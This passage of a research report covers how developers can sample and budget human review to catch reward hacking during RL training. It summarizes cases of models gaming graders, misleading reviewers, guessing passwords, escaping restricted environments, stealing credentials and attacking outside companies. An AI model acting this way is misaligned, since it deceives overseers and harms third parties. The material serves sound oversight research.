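Within a loop, the developer can target outputs that judges dispute, that earn unusual rewards or that strongly affect the update. These signals all miss some exploits, so she also needs a random minimum. A simple way to combine them is to make two independent draws. If an accepted output has probability p of selection in the random draw and t in the targeted one, it escapes both with probability (1 − p)(1 − t). Therefore

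inclusion probability = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − t)

As an example, take 10,000 accepted outputs, of which a signal flags 500. The random draw covers everything at p = 1%, and the targeted draw covers only the flagged outputs, at t = 40%. A flagged output has an inclusion probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.6, or 40.6%, and any other output has 1%. The reviews might turn out like this:

| | Outputs | Reviews | Errors found | Estimated errors |
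|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 203 | 81 | 81 / 0.406 ≈ 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 95 | 2 | 2 / 0.01 = 200 |

The estimated hacked share is 4% (400 of 10,000 outputs), although reviewers found errors in 28% of the outputs they read. Half of the estimated errors are among outputs that the signal did not flag. Reviewers found only two errors in 95 reviews of those outputs, which is compatible with a true total of anywhere from about 25 to 700. A developer who needs a better estimate has to shift reviews from the targeted draw to the random one.

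She must fix t before anyone reads the outputs. A rule such as "review the 100 highest rewards" is fine, because t is 1 for those outputs and 0 for the rest. If a reviewer picks outputs on a hunch, t is unknown. Those reviews are still useful for finding exploits, but she should then base the estimate only on the random draw, dividing each error found there by p.

Without the random draw, reviewers have no valid estimate for the unflagged outputs, so the hacked share of the whole loop in this example could be anything from about 2% to 97%. Adding targeted reviews wouldn't narrow that range. Ao and colleagues prove that a simple average of selectively audited results can stay biased even with infinitely many audits.

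In training, the unreviewed region can also fill up with exploits. If the trainer penalizes the exploits that reviewers catch, variants that don't trigger the signal keep their full reward, and the update favours them. This can happen even if the policy has no knowledge of the selection rule. Similarly, in the low-pass auditing experiments, which used automatic checks, exploits became concentrated in the groups that the rule rarely checked when the penalty was too weak.

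A sensible approach is to set the minimum number of random reviews first, based on the smallest exploit the developer wants to catch outside the flagged region, and then use the rest of the budget for targeted picks.

### Raising the rate as evidence accumulates

A fixed review rate spends as much on a healthy loop as on one where reviewers keep finding errors. With *escalation*, the rate starts low and rises as evidence of a problem builds up. Li sets the rate for each topic with the formula

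rate = base rate + (1 − base rate) × (evidence score / alarm threshold)

The evidence score is the same kind of running bet used in the alarm described earlier. The fraction on the right can't exceed 1, so the rate is 100% when the score reaches the threshold and the alarm goes off. The rate depends only on earlier results, so each item's inclusion probability is known before the check and the alarm's guarantee still holds.

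With Li's threshold of 300 and a base rate of 10%, the checking rate is only 19% when the score reaches 30, and 55% when it reaches 150. Because the score grows by multiplication, it stays low most of the time. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from checks made at close to the base rate, which makes escalation slow.

Li compared escalation with fixed rates on the mild drop in creative-writing quality across 60 runs. The cost is a fraction of the cost of having the strong model check every item, and it includes 0.125 for running the cheap judge on every item. The delay is the median number of items between the change and the alarm in the runs that detected the change.

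| Rule | Runs missed | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation from 2% | 95% | 750 | 0.21 |
| Escalation from 5% | 82% | 710 | 0.23 |
| Escalation from 10% | 53% | 706 | 0.28 |
| Fixed 20% | 50% | about 660 | 0.33 |
| Fixed 30% | 28% | about 585 | 0.43 |
| Check everything | 2% | 327 | 1.00 |

Escalation from 10% detected the drop almost as often as a fixed rate of 20%. Its advantage was clearest on healthy streams, where it checked about 11% of items instead of 20%, which would nearly halve the reviewers' routine work. The fixed rate was more reliable on the severe drop, missing it in 12% of runs, compared with 22% for escalation. When escalation started from a very low base rate of 1%, it missed the mild drop in every run.

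Reviewers' findings should trigger the increase in the review rate, rather than the cheap judge's scores. Li tested a rule that checked more items when the cheap judge's score was close to the normal level. It caught the mild drop every time, but only by checking about three quarters of all items. Another published rule used the cheap judge's scores to predict where a check would add the most evidence. The cheap judge overrated the answers so consistently that this rule never raised the review rate above its base rate. A judge that a policy has learned to fool would be an equally poor trigger.

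Li's strong model returned its scores immediately, but human reviewers take time. Ao and colleagues show that their method stays valid when audits arrive late, and that late audits postpone the decision by at most the longest delay. However, the systems they compare don't change during that delay, while a policy in training does, so the exploit can keep growing until the results arrive and the review rate can be adjusted.

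With several loops, escalation in one takes reviewers away from the others. The developer can cover the extra work by keeping some hours in reserve or by cutting targeted reviews in healthy loops. Each loop should keep its minimum of random reviews even during an emergency elsewhere, because those reviews are how the developer will notice the next problem.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes training episodes screened mainly by other models. At every training step, a classifier based on Claude Opus 4.8 sampled episodes, each a complete run through a task. It looked for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials and judged whether they had earned a reward. On a large family of coding tasks, it found rewarded cheating in about 0.06%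 of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model compared on a set of shared tasks.

People could hardly measure a rate of 0.06% on their own, because they would need about 5,000 random reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic reports that experts read "hundreds of transcripts", but that figure covers the whole alignment assessment, including tests of the finished model. In the card's account of training, Anthropic does not say how many training transcripts people read or how they divided their reviews among kinds of task.

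Early in the run, manual review still found that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive actions. A small fraction of the training mix opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, which encouraged it to guess common ones or even create new access keys. Anthropic explains that model classifiers often can't tell what counts as reward hacking in such complex settings. In a later test on tasks without this flaw, every Claude model Anthropic tried guessed passwords in every attempt.

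Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment. About half rewarded hacking or left an obvious way to do it, and the company temporarily removed these from future runs. It had tested new environments before use, but with older models that were too weak to find some of the hacks, and it had not retested older environments when its testing improved. A minimum amount of review for each environment during training would be a useful second check against both problems.

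The card also gives an example of the choice of tasks determining what a monitor detects. The classifier for misuse of passwords and other credentials flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes on a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes over the full training mix, which included newer environments. That figure includes attempts that the model later abandoned.

Anthropic has also used targeted selection. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, describes an automatic pipeline that periodically sampled training transcripts and looked for internal model activity associated with reward hacking and deception. In evaluations of the model's ability to do AI research, people checked every run that got the maximum score, according to *Reward Hacking*, another page of the summary. Evaluations produce few enough top-scoring runs for people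 to read them all.

Some faults affect a whole loop and can be found without sampling its outputs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI built an automatic system to detect whether the models grading its training runs could read the policy's private reasoning, scanned past runs with it, and found some where they could. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. A reviewer who saw only the final outputs would have had little chance of noticing the fault, but inspecting each loop's settings once could reveal it.

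Anthropic's classifier rates don't show how many cases the classifiers missed. Anthropic built the classifiers for lying and credential misuse to flag only clear-cut cases, so their rates probably understate the problem. Human review of a random sample of unflagged episodes would help estimate how many cases were missed. If reviewers read 600 and found no rewarded cheating, the rate among unflagged episodes would be below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. That limit is still eight times the classifier's rate for coding tasks.

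## Weighing reviewer cost against undetected reward hacking

A developer who knows which outputs to review, and in which loops, still has to decide how many reviews to pay for. More reviews make it less likely that an exploit will run for a long time before anyone sees it, but beyond some point they may cost more than the damage they prevent.

### A simple cost formula

Suppose an exploit appears early in a run of T steps and makes up a share q of the accepted outputs. At each step, people review n accepted outputs at random, at a cost of c each. A reviewer who reads an example of the exploit recognizes it with probability s, the reviewer's *sensitivity*. Each review then has a chance qs of catching the exploit, so the average wait is 1/(nqs) steps. If every undetected step does damage worth L,

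total cost = cnT + L/(nqs)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the whole run, and the second is the expected loss before detection. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

n = √(L/(cTqs))

Take some invented figures: c = $10, T = 1,000, q = 2% and L = $2,000.

| Sensitivity (s) | Best number of reviews per step | Average wait | Cost of reviews | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
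| 0.8 | 3.5 | 18 steps | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 25 steps | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Less sensitive reviewers therefore cost the developer twice over, because she buys more reviews and still waits longer.

Moderate errors in the inputs have a limited effect on the total cost because n depends on the square root of each input. A developer who buys twice or half as many reviews as she should pays 25% more in total, and misjudging L by a factor of four has the same effect. Misjudging L by a factor of 100 is serious because it raises the total to about five times the minimum.

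The formula assumes exactly one exploit. If the chance of an exploit is one in four, the developer should use a quarter of L, which halves the number of reviews. The formula also omits the reviewers' turnaround time. A delay of 20 steps between seeing the exploit and responding to it adds 20 × $2,000, or $40,000, and buying more reviews doesn't reduce that cost.

Some runs should get no reviews. An occasional review catches the exploit at a random point in the run, so on average it prevents half of the total damage, LT. The review is worth its cost only if qs × LT/2 is more than c. With these values of c, q and s, an exploit that lasted the whole run would have to do more than $1,250 of damage to justify a review.

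### Unknown shares, growing exploits and irreversible harm

The developer doesn't know q before she finds the exploit. If she plans for 2% and the true share is 0.5%, her total cost is about $177,000, compared with $141,000 if she had known. But this assumes that a rare exploit does as much damage per step as a common one. That is reasonable if she has to throw away all the training since the exploit began. If the damage is proportional to the exploit's share, q drops out of the calculation. Let K be the damage per step when every accepted output is an exploit, so that L = Kq. Then

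n = √(K/(cTs))

With K = $100,000, the best rate is 3.5 reviews per step no matter how common the exploit is, because a rarer exploit takes longer to find but does proportionally less damage in the meantime.

Exploits also grow. The one in the earlier example starts at 0.1% of accepted outputs and doubles every 10 steps. Putting 0.1% into the original formula gives 16 reviews per step, for a total cost of about $205,000. Three reviews per step would cost only about $114,000 in total, because the exploit soon becomes common enough to find with few reviews. Both totals assume that damage stays at $2,000 per step. If damage instead rises with the exploit's share, the best number is again 3.5 reviews per step, however fast the exploit spreads, and the expected loss before detection is $35,000. A 20-step turnaround would then add about $110,000, since the exploit quadruples while the developer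 waits for the result.

A different formula applies when harm is irreversible. Suppose an exploit that survives for 50 steps does $10 million of damage that no rollback can undo. The chance that it goes undetected for that long is about e^(−50nqs). At 3.5 reviews per step, that is 6%, an expected loss of almost $600,000. Minimizing the sum of review cost and expected loss gives 8.4 reviews per step, which costs $84,000 and cuts the chance to one in 800. If nobody can put a price on the harm, the developer can choose a chance she is willing to accept and solve for n. For a chance of one in 1,000, she needs 8.6 reviews per step.

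None of this helps if reviewers can't recognize the exploit at all, because s is then zero and it escapes at any n.

### What a review costs

A $10 review is realistic only for short outputs. The most detailed figures for long ones come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work such as legal documents and spreadsheets. Experts in the relevant occupation took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable, at a cost of $86. Doing the task themselves took 404 minutes and cost $361. These costs are based on median wages, which probably understate what such experienced people charge. In *SurveyForge* (2025), reviewers with doctorates earned $50 an hour and spent one to three hours on each machine-written survey of scientific literature, so each review cost $50 to $150.

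Short tasks are much cheaper. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Reviewers had ten minutes to judge a program and earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

If each review costs $86 and the other invented figures stay the same, the best number of reviews per step falls from 3.5 to 1.2. Total spending on reviews and the expected loss are then about $104,000 each. Expensive reviews therefore lead to later detection, even when the developer spends three times as much on reviews overall.

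### How often reviewers miss a wrong output

Wen and colleagues also provide direct evidence on sensitivity. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. For answering questions about passages, the reward came from a model trained on human judgements of either similar answers or general chatbot conversations. For writing programs, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

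Training hardly improved correctness, but it made wrong outputs much harder to catch. The last column uses the invented figures from the first example:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted by reviewers, before → after | Sensitivity, before → after | Best number of reviews per step, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.59 → 0.35 | 4.1 → 5.4 |
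| Passages, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.53 → 0.30 | 4.3 → 5.8 |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.70 → 0.52 | 3.8 → 4.4 |

The reviewers put in as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs after training. The policy had learned to invent supporting evidence and to argue for wrong answers more consistently. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote.

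These models are now old, and the reviewers were students and freelancers working under time limits, so the percentages are weak evidence about specialists who have an hour to spend. The direction of the change matters more, because a developer who measures her reviewers' sensitivity at the start of a run will probably overestimate it later, just as a judge's false-positive rate measured early can be lower than its later rate. Wen and colleagues found that policies trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

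An average sensitivity can also mislead. If reviewers catch every example of one exploit and none of another, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives a finite wait, but they will never find the second exploit. The developer can test for this by adding known wrong outputs to the review queue. Reviewing about 62 of them, at $10 each, would cost $620 and estimate a sensitivity near 0.8 to within 10 percentage points. She should choose recent mistakes by the policy, including some that fooled the judge.

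Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than sensitivity, and it depends heavily on what they are asked. Experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed 71% of the time on which of two deliverables was better. In *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, three experts marked each item on a detailed checklist as a pass or a fail, and pairs of them agreed 99.8% of the time. An automatic grader agreed with them on 96.2% of items.

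Agreement can be far lower on subjective questions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human ratings of code and the text that describes it, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement ranged from 0.23 for how readable code was to 0.75 for whether a summary covered its content. When six people rated how well a message described a change to a program, they all gave the same score to only 8.5% of messages.

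High agreement doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, though. Wen and colleagues' reviewers could have agreed perfectly that a persuasive wrong answer was right.

### Getting more from each dollar

When the developer buys the best number of reviews, her total cost is 2√(cTL/(qs)). Ways of organizing review can therefore be ranked by c/s, the price of a review divided by its sensitivity. The figures below are invented, except for the $86 from Patwardhan and colleagues:

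| Arrangement | Cost per output | Sensitivity | c/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | $10 | 0.50 | $20 |
| Two reviewers, either can object | $20 | 0.75 | $27 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | $20 | 0.25 | $80 |
| One reviewer with a helpful model | $6 | 0.60 | $10 |
| One reviewer with a model that shares the judge's mistakes | $6 | 0.20 | $30 |
| One expert | $86 | 0.95 | $91 |

Assigning two reviewers to the same output is a poor way to find exploits. Even if they make independent mistakes, the second reviewer would be more useful reading a different output. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the second review is even less useful.

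It makes more sense to get a second opinion only on outputs that the first reviewer rejects. At 3.5 reviews per step, reviewers who wrongly fail 5% of good outputs raise about 170 false alarms over 1,000 steps. Rechecking every rejection would add only about $2,000 to a $35,000 review budget. A second review is especially useful if the labels will change the reward, because a wrong label would then suppress a good answer. On questions as subjective as those studied by He and colleagues, though, reviewers may disagree only because both views are reasonable.

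Model assistance can make a review cheaper or more sensitive. A model might write tests, point out weak steps or look up a claim, and the computing is cheap compared with the reviewer's time. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could grade 1,000 health questions against detailed checklists for $133. That is about 13 cents each, while even a short human review costs several dollars.

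The assistant may accept the same wrong outputs as the judge and persuade the reviewer to accept them too. Wen and colleagues note that few studies of assisted review have tested it on subtle, misleading errors. The best evidence of reliability in Plesner and Northcutt's study is that two experts checked 50 of Claude's labels and found no mistakes, but this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. The experts were also checking verdicts that the model had already given, which may be easier to accept than to reach independently. A developer should therefore measure sensitivity on planted errors both with and without the assistant.

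By this measure, a $10 reviewer is better value than the $86 expert unless the cheaper reviewer catches fewer than about one in nine examples of the exploit. That can easily happen on specialist work, and cheaper reviewers may then find nothing in thousands of reviews. A reasonable compromise is to use cheaper reviewers for most outputs and send experts a small random sample, including outputs that the cheaper reviewers passed.

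### How much damage a flawed reward does

The loss per step is the hardest input to estimate. The easiest part of it to estimate is wasted computing, which costs little in small experiments. Each run in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) took about 64 hours on one GPU. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $192, less than the price of 20 short reviews. If a failed run only had to be repeated, repeating it would be cheaper than reviewing it. A few days of lost training cost a large developer far more.

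The damage to the trained model may also be small. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on simple programming problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. They used ordinary tests on separate problems as the trusted check. When they reversed all the results for 20% of the groups, the model's average score late in training was within one percentage point of its score with correct rewards. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a somewhat larger loss is possible. At 30%, the average was about two points below the score with correct rewards.

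The advantages explain this tolerance. Reversing every verdict in a group changes its list of advantages from A to −A. If this happens with probability p, the average is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction but has 60% of its usual strength, and at 50% noise it falls to zero. Errors that affect single outputs do more harm, because they change which answers in the group look best. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed the results for a random 10% of individual outputs, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%.

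Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their study of cheap judges, which used real judges in place of artificial noise. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with a choice of 12 model judges. Policies trained with one inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge tested, and captured 95% of the available improvement. Grading with Gemma 4 26B cost 98.8% less than grading with the strongest models.

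There were exceptions. The smallest policy ended well below its starting score when trained with a weak judge, and an 8-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers also got worse. For the cheapest selection rule, the gap averaged 2.7 points but reached 6.2 on one test. Three frontier models scored all these results in place of people, so the scores would not show the damage if a policy had learned to fool those models as well.

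### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The case against tolerating checker errors comes from errors that follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums with decimals. They modified a correct checker to accept wrong answers under chosen conditions, so the original could serve as the trusted one. Random errors only slowed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to use another.

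*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when a checker accepted wrong answers containing a particular word, the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the word. Accuracy stopped improving too early and ended at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", but fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With a correct checker, final accuracy was 85.6%.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*. They compute every output's advantage using correct rewards, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger:

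C = average true advantage of outputs with the trigger

Answers that began with "Certainly" usually contained proper arithmetic, so rewarding the word did not teach the model to stop calculating. Answers that mentioned Python tended to include a program and an invented result, so rewarding them taught the model to make up numbers. Common triggers with a negative C led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to die out.

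The starting error rate poorly predicted how training would go. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. Accepting close answers only if they fell on one side of the right answer halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

Using the correct checker at every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. With 256 outputs per step and 500 steps, that is 64,000 checks, which would cost $640,000 if people did them at $10 each. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. It would be much cheaper for a few reviewers to identify the trigger and for the developer to fix the checker.

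### Do random and exploitable errors explain the disagreement?

Gupta and Joshi argue that the two sets of findings mostly describe different errors. Random errors slow learning, because the policy can't learn to cause them. Errors the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Errors that follow a pattern but give the policy nothing to exploit fall in between and may gradually erode accuracy.

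Training tolerated random errors in the study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, who drew new errors each time a problem came up, so there was no lasting weakness to exploit. They say that this artificial noise does not represent persistent blind spots. In one experiment they used a 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, and the policy's true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising, which looks like exploitation. A 30-billion-parameter judge led to a final score of 86.9%, close to the 88.4% from real tests.

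This explanation is incomplete because the effects of random errors are not always mild. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so tolerance of random errors may partly be a property of that family.

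Systematic errors in a judge do not always cause harm. Every real judge has some, yet most of the inexpensive judges that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested worked well. An error becomes dangerous when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. Developers usually learn that this has happened only afterward. They can't use conditional advantage to predict it, because the calculation requires a known trigger and trusted labels.

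For the cost formula, the developer can treat L as an average over these possibilities. If there is an 80% chance that the errors are harmless and a 20% chance of an exploit that does $10,000 of damage per step, L is $2,000, as in the first example. The distinction also affects whether she interrupts a run. A steady 5% of unrelated mistakes may not justify it, but a smaller share of similar mistakes that grows each day probably does.

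### Harm beyond the training task

Undetected reward hacking can do damage beyond a lower score. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research among the effects. Further training with human feedback removed the behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

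In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the effect at the UK's AI Security Institute and found it was weaker. They used open models and told them about the available tricks, either in the prompt or through invented documents in earlier training. Most of the models learned to cheat, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. When models learned about the tricks from documents alone, those that went on to cheat misbehaved at an average rate of between 6% and 13% across the tests. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague, and the rate on that test reached 65% in one run. In another experiment, which accidentally combined both methods, the largest model behaved better after training.

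The most serious results come from a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. The trained model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that its goals included self-preservation or sabotaging research.

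The experiment used environments chosen because they were exploitable, so it doesn't give the probability of such an outcome in an ordinary run. The researchers regard it as a plausible picture of training without serious efforts to prevent cheating. Golechha and colleagues also mostly tested models once cheating had become common. Neither experiment shows what effect the first hundred or so rewarded exploits would have. If a judge accepts 250 outputs per step and reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.8, a developer with 3.5 reviews per step should expect 250/(3.5 × 0.8), or about 90, rewarded exploits before detecting one.

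Some damage has already reached outsiders. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 revealed it. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, but days later the models found another way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A rollback can't undo an attack on another company, and a developer who counts only her own losses will set L too low.

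Tests after training can't be relied on to reveal an exploit that reviewers missed, so it can keep causing losses after training ends. Anthropic says its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that in cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary alignment tests barely distinguished their model from a well-behaved one.

Developers can also try to reduce the harm from an undetected exploit. Rogero describes *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. The model then learns to cheat when it has permission, which seems to weaken the link between cheating and other misbehavior. Researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and it has known gaps. But if it cut L to a quarter of its value, the best number of reviews and the total cost would both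 fall by half.
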